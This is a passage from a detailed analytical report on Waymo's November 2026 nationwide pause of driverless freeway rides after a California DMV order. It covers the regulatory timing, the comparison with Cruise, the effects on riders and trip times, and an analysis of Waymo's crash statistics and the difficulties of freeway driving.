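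Waymo had not announced the change either, although it had stopped selling freeway rides in all its markets the same day. It had confirmed its May pause to the press within two days.

The DMV has not explained the delay. It may have been waiting until the five-day period for requesting a hearing ended, because the news broke the day after it would have expired. But the timing could be a coincidence. The Chronicle may have learned of the order from someone else and asked about it, in which case the DMV's emails were answers to reporters and not a planned announcement.

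The delay does not appear to have broken any rule. The sections on restrictions require the DMV to inform the company, but not the public. The company must then notify the owners of the affected vehicles, but Waymo owns these vehicles itself.

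## Waymo's decision to stop freeway rides in every market

On the day the California order took effect, Waymo also stopped selling freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. According to ABC News, a Waymo spokesperson told the Associated Press by email that the company had "temporarily restricted commercial freeway rides in all markets where we operate that service". The spokesperson did not say how long the restriction would last.

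### What stopped and what continued

Waymo stopped offering freeway trips to paying riders in all five markets where they had been available. Riders could still book trips on surface streets, where Waymo said it was serving more than half a million trips a week. Its cars continued testing on freeways with autonomous specialists behind the wheel.

The California order also bars driverless trips without a paying passenger, such as those carrying employees or driving empty to the next pickup. It is less clear whether Waymo stopped these trips in Arizona, Florida and Texas, because its spokespeople described the pause differently. The email to the AP referred to "commercial freeway rides", which would still allow an empty car to use a freeway in Phoenix. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* printed a broader statement, in which the company said it had restricted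 "freeway operations across our other operating markets". TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*, which draws on the New York Times, reports that a spokesman, Chris Pappas, said Waymo had pulled its vehicles off freeways nationwide.

The broader reading is more likely because, when Waymo told the AP what freeway driving would continue, it mentioned only tests with a specialist at the wheel.

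| | Bay Area and Los Angeles | Phoenix, Miami and Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless rides on freeways | Barred by the DMV | Stopped by Waymo |
| Other driverless trips on freeways | Barred by the DMV | Probably stopped by Waymo |
| Freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel | Continuing | Continuing |
| Who can allow driverless freeway trips again | The DMV, then Waymo | Waymo |

The headline of Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) is wrong, because California's order applied only within the state. The article itself quotes another spokesperson, Dana Gallagher, and correctly reports that Waymo complied with the order and voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets. But it also says the pause applied in "all 15 U.S. cities" where Waymo runs, although only five of them had freeway rides.

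### The date

The pause began on Wednesday 11 November. In an AP story published on Tuesday 17 November, the spokesperson said the suspension took effect "last Wednesday". Pappas also said the cars left the freeways on the day of the order.

Several articles published on 18 November make it seem that the pause began later than it did. Potter wrote that the move came "days after" the DMV's finding. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, wrote that Waymo had "since paused" its rides, and Dnistran wrote that the company "will pull" its cars from the freeways. None of the three gives a date for the pause. The order and the pause had both become public the day before, and the writers seem to have taken the date of the announcement as the date of Waymo's decision.

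The only sources for the earlier date are two Waymo spokespeople. Riders would have had trouble noticing the change, because a car might avoid the freeway even before the pause. A slow ride from San Francisco to San José on 12 November, for example, would not have proved much. But Waymo had little to gain from giving a false date, and any rider with a record of a freeway trip in Phoenix on 14 November could have disproved it.

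Nobody has reported what time the pause began, or whether Waymo decided on it before or after receiving the order. Waymo's statement described the DMV's restriction first, then said the company had "also" restricted its other markets, which suggests that the order came first.

### The reasons Waymo gave

Waymo explained the pause in one sentence, saying it had restricted freeway operations elsewhere "in alignment with our safety-first principles" and "to evaluate our performance".

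Waymo's May statement to Fox Business mentioned software work and a return "soon". The November statement mentions neither, probably because Waymo had already made its repair and its cars had continued to enter closed lanes. In it, Waymo says it is evaluating its performance, which may mean it does not yet know what went wrong.

Waymo did not say what it would measure in its evaluation, what result would lead it to resume freeway rides in Phoenix, or whether the evaluation covered traffic breaks as well as construction zones. It also did not explain why it had to stop the rides to do the evaluation. It could have studied the records of past trips while the service continued, as companies do with most faults. Stopping the service makes sense if Waymo thought the risk of another closed-lane entry was unacceptable, or expected others to think so, but it said neither.

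Waymo also kept selling freeway rides until 11 November, six days after the three cars entered the closure near Burlingame. In May, its Field Safety Committee had restricted freeway driving within a day. If safety-first principles required Waymo to leave the freeways of three other states because of what happened in Burlingame, the same reasoning already applied on 6 November.

What changed on 11 November was that the DMV acted. So the pause was voluntary in the sense that no known order required it outside California, but Waymo probably would not have made the same decision that day if the DMV had left its permits alone. (It may have taken smaller steps in between, such as keeping its cars away from one stretch of Route 101. The public learned of the April restriction only from the June recall filing, so a quiet measure of that kind would be in character.)

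Potter also quotes Waymo as saying that it "took public feedback seriously" while working on fixes and that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents". The second phrase is hard to reconcile with the pause, since a company that believed its problem was isolated would have had little reason to stop freeway rides in Miami. The phrase does not appear in the other published versions of Waymo's statement, so it deserves little weight.

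### Silence from Arizona, Florida and Texas

News coverage of the pause mentions no request or comment from officials in the other three states. The AP's reporter, who filed from Phoenix, Waymo's oldest market, quoted only Waymo and the California DMV.

The only hint that Waymo contacted officials outside California is its statement that it was working with "the California DMV and other state officials" to resume freeway operations. "Other state officials" could mean officials of other states, or other California officials, such as the Highway Patrol or the transport department that runs the freeways. Waymo said it had notified state regulators of the May pause, so it may well have notified regulators in Arizona, Florida and Texas in November too. That would not mean those regulators had demanded the pause.

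These states may have had the power to act, despite their silence. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's self-driving tests in March 2018, eight days after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to hold a state authorization for commercial driverless service, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or withdraw that authorization if the cars endanger the public. Florida has the lightest rules of the three.

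The silence of officials outside California doesn't show that they were content with Waymo's freeway driving. By the time the public learned of the California order, Waymo had been off their freeways for six days, so they had no freeway rides left to stop. If Waymo had continued those rides in Phoenix after California declared its freeway driving an imminent hazard, Arizona officials would presumably have had to say whether they agreed.

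The pause is compulsory in California and voluntary in the other three states, which matters most for how it ends. As TechSpot points out, California's order requires Waymo to submit its next fix to a regulator before its cars can return to the state's freeways. No similar requirement is known to apply in the other states, so Waymo could resume freeway rides in Phoenix before the Bay Area, as it did for a few days in the summer.

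### Why Waymo went further than the order

Waymo has not explained why it extended the pause beyond California, so what follows is inference.

The most obvious reason is that the fault is in software that Waymo's cars share across markets. In the spring, cars had entered closed lanes in both Arizona and California, and nobody has suggested that they detect cones better in one state than in the other. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall that followed the November pause covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

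Waymo had also tried a local restriction before, apparently only in Phoenix, and the Bay Area entries followed within a month. Anyone at Waymo who remembered this would have hesitated to stop freeway rides in California while continuing them in Phoenix.

The shared software helps explain why Waymo paused freeway rides in every market, but it doesn't explain the timing well. The software was just as widely shared between 5 and 11 November, when Waymo was still selling freeway rides in all five markets, so something else must have triggered the decision.

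Waymo probably stopped freeway rides in every market in large part to protect its case in California. The DMV said it would keep the restriction if "additional information" showed that freeway operations were still an imminent hazard, and it did not limit this to information from California. If a Waymo had driven into a work crew in Miami in late November, that would have been especially damaging evidence. Even entering a work zone without hurting anyone would have undercut any claim that the company had fixed the problem or was controlling it. By pausing the rides, Waymo stood to lose some revenue and some goodwill from riders with longer trips, which seems a small loss compared with that risk.

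The order also changed Waymo's legal position in the other states. Before 11 November, a crash in a closed lane in Texas would have led to a lawsuit about a known defect that the company believed it had repaired. After that date, the injured person's lawyer could have told a jury that a regulator had found this kind of driving to be an imminent hazard, and that Waymo had read the finding and sent the car out anyway. Courts can award punitive damages for such conduct, a risk Waymo's lawyers would almost certainly have recognized.

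The timing of the federal recalls weakens the theory that Waymo paused freeway rides on 11 November because it knew a recall was coming. Waymo announced two recalls on Friday 20 November, nine days into the pause, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal rules give a manufacturer five working days to report a defect after deciding that one exists. If Waymo filed at about the time of its announcement, it probably made that decision on or after 13 November, when the pause had already begun. In the spring, Waymo had also left the freeways before it decided on a recall.

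The pause and the recall had the same cause, which was Waymo's cars driving into closed lanes. Waymo must have known by 11 November that a recall was possible, because it had recalled its cars over the same behaviour five months earlier. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes that led to the new recall, while the DMV cited three cars. Driverless freeway trips stopped on the 11th, so those entries almost certainly happened before then, though Waymo may not yet have found them all in its records. If any happened outside California, Waymo had a local reason to stop freeway rides there too.

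NHTSA was also a source of pressure on Waymo, because its authority covers all fifty states. Dnistran reported that the agency had opened an investigation earlier in November into another Waymo software fix, which was meant to keep the cars from passing stopped school buses. NHTSA was already investigating whether one Waymo fix had worked when three more cars drove into a freeway closure that an earlier fix should have kept them from entering. By stopping freeway rides in every market, Waymo made it less likely that NHTSA would press it to do so.

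The shared software made a California-only pause hard to defend, and the order made it risky. Caution may also have played a part, but it is hard to separate from self-interest because both favored the same decision.

### Cruise in October 2023

Waymo was the second robotaxi company, after Cruise, to stop nationwide when the California DMV restricted or suspended its permits.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless operations in every other city, including Phoenix, Houston and Austin. Cruise said it wanted to "rebuild public trust" and that no new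 incident had prompted the decision.

Cruise's case was similar to Waymo's. In both cases, the DMV acted within California, and the company then stopped in other states without a known order to do so. Both companies initially kept testing with people behind the wheel, and both issued a recall within two weeks. Cruise's recall covered 950 cars.

Cruise's car had badly injured someone, while Waymo's had entered closed lanes and, by the company's account, touched nobody. The DMV was accordingly much harsher with Cruise. Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, told reporters that the state had been more forceful with Waymo than regulators have typically been with the industry, according to TechSpot. That may be true in general, despite the Cruise case.

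Waymo's pause was narrower than Cruise's. Cruise shut down its whole driverless service, and in mid-November 2023 it stopped its supervised driving on public roads too. Waymo stopped freeway rides in five markets but kept operating on all other types of road, so it could sustain a long pause far more easily than Cruise could.

The cases differ most in candour. The DMV suspended Cruise partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said that Cruise had shown it video of the collision only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed the affair for Cruise, concluded in January 2024 that the company's staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had then failed to tell the officials what it showed.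 In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The DMV has not accused Waymo of anything like this. Waymo has told the public little about the pause, but that is much less serious than withholding information about a pedestrian's injuries from a regulator. It is also easier to recover from, because the DMV has to rely on Waymo's own data to decide whether a repair works.

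Cruise never again carried paying passengers without a driver. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, just under 14 months after the suspension.

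## What changed for riders

Riders in all five freeway markets could still book a Waymo on 12 November, but the car would use only surface streets. This made no difference to short trips within a city. It affected riders who already had freeway access and were going to an airport or from one end of an operating area to the other.

### How a trip gets onto a freeway

Riders can't specifically request a freeway trip. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes a "freeway" preference in the app, and LAist's coverage of the Los Angeles launch described a "freeway list" that people could opt into. Both appear to mean the interest list that Waymo used again when freeway rides returned in July. According to Waymo's rider help page *Freeway routes*, the company notifies people on the list when they have access.

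From then on, the software chooses the roads for each trip. According to *Waymo is hitting the highway*, an article on the November 2025 launch, it selects the freeway if that is significantly faster. Waymo has not published how many minutes a freeway must save. The app shows the route and the estimated drop-off time before the rider books, and Waymo recommends checking them even for long rides, which may also stay on surface streets. The company can also keep cars off part of a freeway in advance, for example because of heavy traffic, or reroute a car during the trip.

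When Waymo pauses freeway rides, the app still offers a route, but a slower one. The clearest description comes from the May pause. *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that customers who opened the app on Thursday 21 May found that trips of a few minutes by freeway would take much longer on local roads. The article gives no times for particular trips.

Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026) reported that in November, riders who chose San Francisco's airport as their destination saw the message "This trip will take longer. Your route doesn't use the freeway." The article is unsigned and gets the date of the California order wrong by six days, and no other outlet has quoted the message. Still, the message is plausible given what the app did in May.

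Austin works differently because riders request an ordinary Uber, and Uber may send a Waymo. Waymo's interest list is in its own app, so it is unclear how Austin riders got freeway access, or whether they had to ask for it. The help page covers only the other four areas because it dates from before Austin's freeways opened to riders. Austin riders probably lost the least from the pause, since Uber can send a human driver who can take the freeway. Elsewhere, a rider who wants the faster route has to open another company's app.

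### Airport trips

Reports conflict on whether Waymo still goes to San Francisco International Airport (SFO). Barmann wrote that, for the second time since the service began in January, Waymo "will not be available for airport trips." The app message that Focal News quoted implies that riders could still book the trip but that it was slower.

The second account is more likely. In May, SFist, the site Barmann writes for, wrote that riders could not take a Waymo to the airport over the holiday weekend, "at least not via any freeway", which doesn't rule out a surface route. When Waymo (2026) announced the airport service, it said that pickups and drop-offs would at first take place at the Rental Car Center, a short AirTrain ride from the terminals. Ordinary streets run there from neighbouring San Bruno. The California order also mentions only freeways, not airports.

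Waymo had struggled to gain access to San Francisco International Airport. The airport approved passenger service on 29 January 2026, as the last phase of a pilot programme that began in September 2025 (SFO, 2026). Waymo opened the service to selected riders first and planned to admit everyone over the following months. Freeway rides stopped in May, less than four months after the first passengers. Allowing for their gradual return in August, freeway rides have been available for roughly seven of the first ten months of passenger service at the airport.

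How much the pause affects trips to San José's airport depends on where the rider starts. These trips used some surface streets even when freeways were open, according to Waymo's *Announcements*, a page of notices to riders. Riders coming from nearby parts of San José may notice no change, but those coming from San Francisco lose the freeway for most of the journey.

In Phoenix, the pause slowed trips to the outer suburbs but did not cut off the airport. Before paying customers could take freeways, Waymo had already given nearly 100,000 rides to and from Sky Harbor and extended kerbside service at the terminals to all hours.

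### A Phoenix airport trip in numbers

Waymo (2024) wrote that a trip from Sky Harbor to the northern parts of Scottsdale "can be 50% faster" on the AZ-101 freeway than on city streets. Losing the freeway would double the travel time if this means that the freeway trip takes half as long, but would add only 50% if it means that the car travels at one and a half times the speed.

A rough calculation, using approximate distances and assumed speeds, supports the smaller figure. A hypothetical ride from Sky Harbor to Scottsdale Quarter, a shopping centre in north Scottsdale, is about 24 miles by freeway, including 4 miles on surface streets. The route that uses only surface streets is shorter, at about 18 miles.

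| Assumed average speeds | With the freeway | Surface streets only |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway 60 mph, surface streets 25 mph | 30 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Freeway 60 mph, surface streets 20 mph | 32 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Freeway 35 mph, surface streets 25 mph | 44 minutes | 43 minutes |

In the first case, the surface trip takes nearly 50% longer, which matches the second reading of Waymo's claim. In the second case, slower traffic lights and busier streets raise the added time to 22 minutes. In the third case, the freeway is congested and the pause adds no time. Waymo's software would probably have kept that trip on surface streets anyway. Surface streets usually slow down at rush hour too, so the real difference would rarely disappear.

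A delay of 13 to 22 minutes is annoying but manageable for someone catching a flight, as long as the app shows it before they book. But a human-driven taxi can still take the freeway, so Waymo becomes the slower option on a route where time matters.

### Long trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Miami

Delays could be much longer on the San Francisco Peninsula. Freeways had cut ride times there by as much as 50%, according to the DeepLearning.AI article, so the worst-affected trips now take twice as long. The trip of nearly 50 miles from San Francisco to San José would take about two hours on surface streets at an average of 25 miles an hour. Nobody has reported whether Waymo still accepts bookings for it.

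Freeways have become more important to Waymo's Los Angeles service as its operating area has grown. At launch, the area covered 120 square miles, from Santa Monica to Echo Park, and Waymo's example trip was from Downtown to Culver City. The area now includes places as far apart as Long Beach, Santa Clarita, Anaheim and Irvine, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*. That article warned that local riders could face longer trips but gave no times. Santa Clarita and Irvine are about 70 miles apart, and a robotaxi confined to surface streets is close to useless over that distance. Riders can still use Waymo for local trips.

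Before Waymo offered freeway rides, when all of its service stayed off freeways as it does now, riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained that the cars took longer to cross the city than a normal taxi, according to Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. One San Francisco woman's commute usually took 20 to 30 minutes, but her first Waymo took an hour, as InsideEVs' *‘Usually My Commute Is 20-30 Minutes’* reported. This is a single trip, and she may have complained because it was unusually slow. Part of the delay may also have come from the car's cautious driving, which freeway access would not change.

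No one has published trip times for Miami during either pause. Waymo's operating area there grew by more than 50 square miles after the April opening and now includes Hard Rock Stadium, about 15 miles north of downtown. Trips like the one from downtown to the stadium would have gained the most from Interstate 95. But Waymo had opened Miami's highways only to selected riders, so many people going to the stadium already had no highway access. There are no published accounts of the pause from Austin riders either.

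### Fares, waiting times and notice

None of the coverage reports a change in fares. Waymo's published pricing rule dates from August 2023, when it began charging in San Francisco. The company said it based the fare on the most direct route, showed it before booking, and would not change it if the car took a different route. If that rule still holds, a rider whose car leaves the freeway mid-trip pays the quoted fare.

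The rule doesn't determine how the fare changes when the freeway is unavailable from the start. In the Phoenix example, the surface route is six miles shorter but takes longer, so the fare would fall if based on distance and rise if based on time. Waymo also charges more at busy times, so any one rider would have trouble detecting a small change.

The effect on waiting times is just as uncertain. A car that spends 43 minutes on a trip instead of 30 can serve fewer riders, and empty cars driving to their next pickup probably can't use freeways either. Both would lengthen waits. But some riders with long trips will have switched to Uber, Lyft or their own cars, which leaves more Waymos for everyone else. Any change in waits may have been too small to notice.

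Waymo did little to tell riders about the pause in advance. By 24 November, almost two weeks after it began, the latest entries on Waymo's *Announcements* page still did not mention it. Waymo had used the page for smaller changes. Around the launch of freeway service, it warned Bay Area riders that roadworks on Route 101 might send more trips along I-280, and that repaving on Route 85 might do the reverse. Riders who had read that notice could reasonably have expected one about the nationwide pause.

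If the message in the app appeared as quoted, it is more useful than a notice on a help page, because riders see it while they are deciding. But it doesn't help someone who planned around the old journey time and opens the app 40 minutes before they have to be at the airport.

Waymo is not known to have offered riders a credit for the pause. In the newest entry on the page, it offered Bay Area riders $2.85 in "Waymo Cash", its ride credit, for connecting to public transport within two hours of a Waymo ride, but it didn't present this as compensation. Since riders could see the longer trip time and decline the ride, Waymo had a fair case for not compensating them. The case is weaker for members of Waymo Premier, who pay a monthly fee for priority pickups and other benefits, though Waymo did not list freeway access among those benefits.

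### The share of trips affected

Neither Waymo's statements nor coverage of the two pauses gives the share of Waymo's trips that used freeways. The share was probably small, because freeway rides existed in only five operating areas, not every rider in them had access, and the software used a freeway only when it saved significant time. Most taxi rides are too short for a freeway to save that much time.

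The share of revenue was probably larger, because freeway trips are longer and cost more. Hawkins described airport routes as financially important and wrote that Waymo regards highway driving as crucial to competing with Uber and Lyft. Curry, writing during the May pause, thought that a long freeway pause could put off commuters. That risk is greater the second time, because commuters who came back in August and lost freeway rides again in November have good reason not to rely on them for a daily commute.

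To put the pause in proportion, Waymo said it still served "over half a million trips each week" on surface streets. The figure is weak evidence of the pause's effect. Waymo published it only six days after the pause began, so it may be a rounded total from before 11 November that includes freeway trips. It also doesn't show much growth since May, when Waymo was already providing 500,000 trips a week, according to the Miami Herald. Since then, the company had started service in four more cities and opened several others to everyone. However, "over half a million" could mean 510,000 or 690,000.

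At either 510,000 or 690,000 paid rides a week, Waymo would be far below its target of one million by the end of 2026. The pause makes the target harder to reach but probably doesn't explain most of the gap. To explain even half of it, the pause would have had to reduce weekly rides by about 245,000 if Waymo now gives 510,000, or by 155,000 if it gives 690,000. Roughly a fifth to a third of its rides in early November would have had to disappear because riders gave up on Waymo instead of accepting a slower trip. Waymo would almost certainly have missed the target without the pause, unless its ridership was much higher than it told the public.

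## Waymo's crash record and the difficulty of freeway driving

On 24 September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Seven weeks later the DMV found that their freeway driving was an imminent hazard. Sataua put both claims in one headline. Both can be true, because Waymo's figure describes crashes on surface streets, while the DMV was judging the risk of future driving on freeways.

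### How Waymo gets its figures

The September figures in Waymo's *From the road* cover more than 270 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June. Waymo calculated that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That works out to roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,025.

Waymo explains its method on its Safety Impact Hub, a public web page with a detailed breakdown of its record up to March 2026. The company counts only miles driven with no human driver, including those without passengers, and the total had reached 220.6 million by then. It takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA under a 2021 federal order, and includes crashes regardless of fault. It counts a crash as serious only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury.

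The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars, then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The weighting matters because crash rates vary a lot within a city, and Waymo does much of its driving in dense districts.

On this benchmark, human drivers have 0.23 serious crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.01. Over 220.6 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 50 such crashes, while Waymo had three. A driver with the human crash rate would essentially never have so few over that distance.

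In its figure for all injury crashes, Waymo also assumes that about a third of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and it raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 73%.

The hub's benchmark may be biased against Waymo because it doesn't account for the time of day. The share of miles driven overnight is about four times as large for Waymo's cars as for human drivers, according to Awan (2026) in *Waymo research*, a reprint of a company blog post. Human crash rates are several times higher than average between midnight and 4 a.m. When Waymo's researchers matched the benchmark by hour as well as place, over 127 million miles, they still found 359 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, just over half of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

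The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, summarises an early Waymo study that found an 80% lower injury-crash rate after 7.1 million miles.

The best outside check on Waymo's crash record is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. IIHS researchers reviewed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial incidents, and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse.

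IIHS did its own analysis but had to rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Its president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and added that the current reporting system could not keep track of a large expansion. The study period ended more than ten months before Waymo sold its first freeway ride.

### The missing freeway miles

Waymo says on the hub that it compares crash rates only for surface streets because its freeway mileage is still too limited. It plans to report freeways and surface streets separately once it has enough miles. It does not say how many freeway miles it has driven, and it is unclear whether the 220.6 million miles include freeway driving. If they do, the comparison makes Waymo look slightly safer than it is, since freeways are safer per mile and the human benchmark excludes them.

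Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, or nearly 4 million a week. Freeway rides were open to the public for about 42 weeks before the November pause. At that weekly rate, and with a guess that freeways made up 5% to 10% of its driving, Waymo would have covered roughly 8 million to 16 million freeway miles in that time.

The human rate on freeways must also be estimated. Awan reports that across 50 US urban areas, human drivers have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. If the same ratio holds for serious injuries, the freeway rate is about 0.1 serious crashes per million miles. The table uses this rate to show how little Waymo could prove even if it had never had a serious freeway crash.

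| Freeway miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of having none at the human rate | Highest true rate still plausible after none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.8 | 45% | 3.7 times the human rate |
| 16 million | 1.6 | 20% | 1.9 times the human rate |
| 30 million | 3 | 5% | The human rate |

The last column uses a standard rule of thumb that if no events occur in a given number of miles, the true rate is below three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. So after 8 million freeway miles without a serious crash, Waymo could be much safer than human drivers on freeways or more than three times as dangerous. It would need about 600 million such miles to show a 95% reduction like the one it reports for surface streets.

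A comparison based on less severe crashes would be possible sooner because they are far more common. On the same assumptions, human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes in the freeway miles Waymo had driven by the end of June, even at the 5% share. That is enough for a crude comparison, which Waymo could probably publish now with wide error bars. It would be more relevant to the November dispute than another update on surface streets.

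### How much of the record carries over

Freeway data is lacking, but Waymo's strong driving in cities is some evidence that its cars will also do well on freeways. That evidence is limited because much of Waymo's advantage comes from avoiding types of crashes that rarely happen on freeways.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) sorted crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 groups and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Newer data on Waymo's hub show the same pattern. Human drivers would have had 340 intersection crashes with injuries, while Waymo had 13. Intersection crashes and crashes that injured pedestrians and cyclists account for nearly two-thirds of the injury crashes Waymo avoided. Freeways have no intersections and, outside construction zones, very few pedestrians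 or cyclists.

The crash types that matter on freeways are rear-end crashes, sideswipes and other lateral crashes, single-vehicle crashes, and secondary crashes that follow an earlier one. Waymo had 105 of these with injuries, about 65% fewer than the expected 302. The smallest reduction was for rear-end crashes, at 48%. These figures come from driving at surface-street speeds, but they are decent evidence that Waymo's cars keep their lanes and their distance better than people do. On an ordinary stretch of open freeway, they may well be safer than the average driver.

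The DMV's complaint was about closed stretches.

### Closed lanes leave no trace in crash data

When a Waymo drives between two cones, passes a work crew and leaves at the next exit without hitting anything, the trip slightly improves Waymo's crash rate because it adds a few miles and no collisions.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also omits some cases in which people get hurt, because it includes only crashes in which Waymo's own car made physical contact. If a road worker broke a leg jumping out of the way of a Waymo, or a patrol car swerved to block one and hit another vehicle, Waymo might have to report the event to NHTSA but would leave it out of the comparison. The rule is fair in that police records also omit human-driven vehicles that touched nothing. But it makes the statistics poorly suited to detecting the danger of Waymos driving into closed lanes, and there is no benchmark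 for how often human drivers do this.

Waymo's two freeway recalls list 24 closed-lane entries in 2026, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. If one in ten had ended with somebody badly hurt, that would have added 2.4 serious crashes to the three on the hub. Waymo's total would then be between five and six, against about 50 for human drivers, and it could still advertise 89% fewer serious crashes. But over 16 million freeway miles, those 2.4 crashes come to 0.15 per million, which is 50% above the estimated human rate for freeway crashes of every kind. A single fault would have made the cars more dangerous than human drivers on freeways while barely changing Waymo's overall record.

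The one-in-ten figure is an illustration. If the true figure is one in a hundred, the fault adds only about 15% of the human rate, and Waymo may still be safer than human drivers on freeways. Sixteen entries without a reported collision are too few to distinguish one in ten from one in a hundred.

The DMV did not need to settle this, because the test in its rules is whether severe injury is substantially likely, with no comparison to human drivers. Waymo also says on the hub that its crash comparison is not meant to define whether the cars are safe enough, and that it decides this through separate safety reviews before each release. The comparison pools crashes from all versions of Waymo's hardware and software, so a good average since 2020 is weak evidence of how safe the version that drove into the Burlingame closure was.

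Three days before Burlingame, Tsipursky (2026) wrote in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that a robotaxi may be safer than a human on an average road in normal conditions, but asked what it would do when conditions became unruly.

### The road that was meant to be easy

Andrew Hawkins wrote in The Verge on 26 November 2026 that Waymo had reversed the expected order by driving millions of urban miles and then struggling on the interstate. Engineers had long expected freeways to be the simple part of automated driving, and Hawkins gave the usual reasons: "no jaywalkers, no unprotected left turns". Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) quotes the passage and names Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, as Hawkins's main interviewee.

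In June, Koopman had set out part of his view in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, which described the spring entries as the third problem that Waymo had tried to patch quickly and failed to solve. He wrote that the company took no apparent action after the first entry on 11 April, and suggested that the cars may have used the closed lanes to get around backed-up traffic. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA said the cars were avoiding "other freeway hazards", which could include a queue but sounds more defensive. If Koopman is right, the spring entries resemble the incident at the I-280 traffic break, where a Waymo also tried to get past a line of held cars.

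His criticism of the quick fixes has held up well, since Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, after the June repair. But it explains why the fault came back better than it explains why the fault first arose on freeways.

The old expectation was right about a car with a person at the wheel. By 2013, Google's engineers had a system that could drive on freeways under an employee's supervision, Timothy Lee recounts in his newsletter Understanding AI. Lee says a long wait followed because removing the supervisor is very difficult, even though building a supervised system is fairly easy. The supervisor handles the few minutes in a thousand hours when driving becomes difficult. Several features of freeways make those minutes harder for a car without a supervisor.

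#### Speed

At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 95 feet per second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, it needs about 245 feet to stop, compared with 48 feet at 25 miles an hour. Hard braking on a freeway raises the risk of being hit from behind, so a careful driver brakes gently, which increases the stopping distance to about 510 feet.

The car therefore has to interpret a closure from much further away. At 25 miles an hour, gentle braking takes about 87 feet, roughly a sixth of the freeway braking distance. A cone six times as far away covers about one thirty-sixth of the area in a camera image, so the software has less visual detail to use when it makes the decision.

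Speed probably explains why the closed-lane entries were dangerous better than it explains why they happened. At freeway speed, a car may detect a ramp-closure sign too late to avoid the ramp, which could fit the Phoenix cases. But Elliot Slade said that his car sped up after passing the cones. It had plenty of time to identify the lane as closed and failed to do so.

#### Layouts that contradict the map

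Waymo's cars carry detailed maps of the lanes. On a freeway the map is nearly always right, because the road has no parked cars or delivery vans and the lanes run unchanged for miles. A night-time closure makes the map wrong within an hour. The map and the painted lines still show an open lane, and only a row of cones and a few signs mark it as closed. Software that has learned to rely on the map and the paint must immediately stop doing so.

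City streets often differ from the map in small ways, so a car driving there gets regular practice at overriding it. This may be why Waymo's cars could drive through thousands of construction zones a day on all roads and still fail at some on freeways.

Road agencies tend to close freeway lanes at night, when traffic is light, and Waymo does an unusually large share of its driving then. Night driving accounts for much of Waymo's advantage over tired and drunk drivers on surface streets, but it probably also exposes Waymo to more closures per mile on freeways.

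#### Rare situations

An hour of freeway driving usually includes little that is new, so self-driving software improves slowly from it. Waymo argues on its hub that its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it routinely handles events that most people meet only occasionally, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. That argument is convincing for city streets but weaker for freeways, where the fleet has driven a small fraction of its miles and difficult events are rarer.

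*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo tried to fill the gap with closed courses and artificial scenarios before the 2025 launch. Simulation can produce many variations on a known problem, but it helps less with problems nobody has thought of, and a traffic break is easy to overlook. By August, The Star was reporting that Waymo's growth kept bringing its cars into situations they weren't prepared for.

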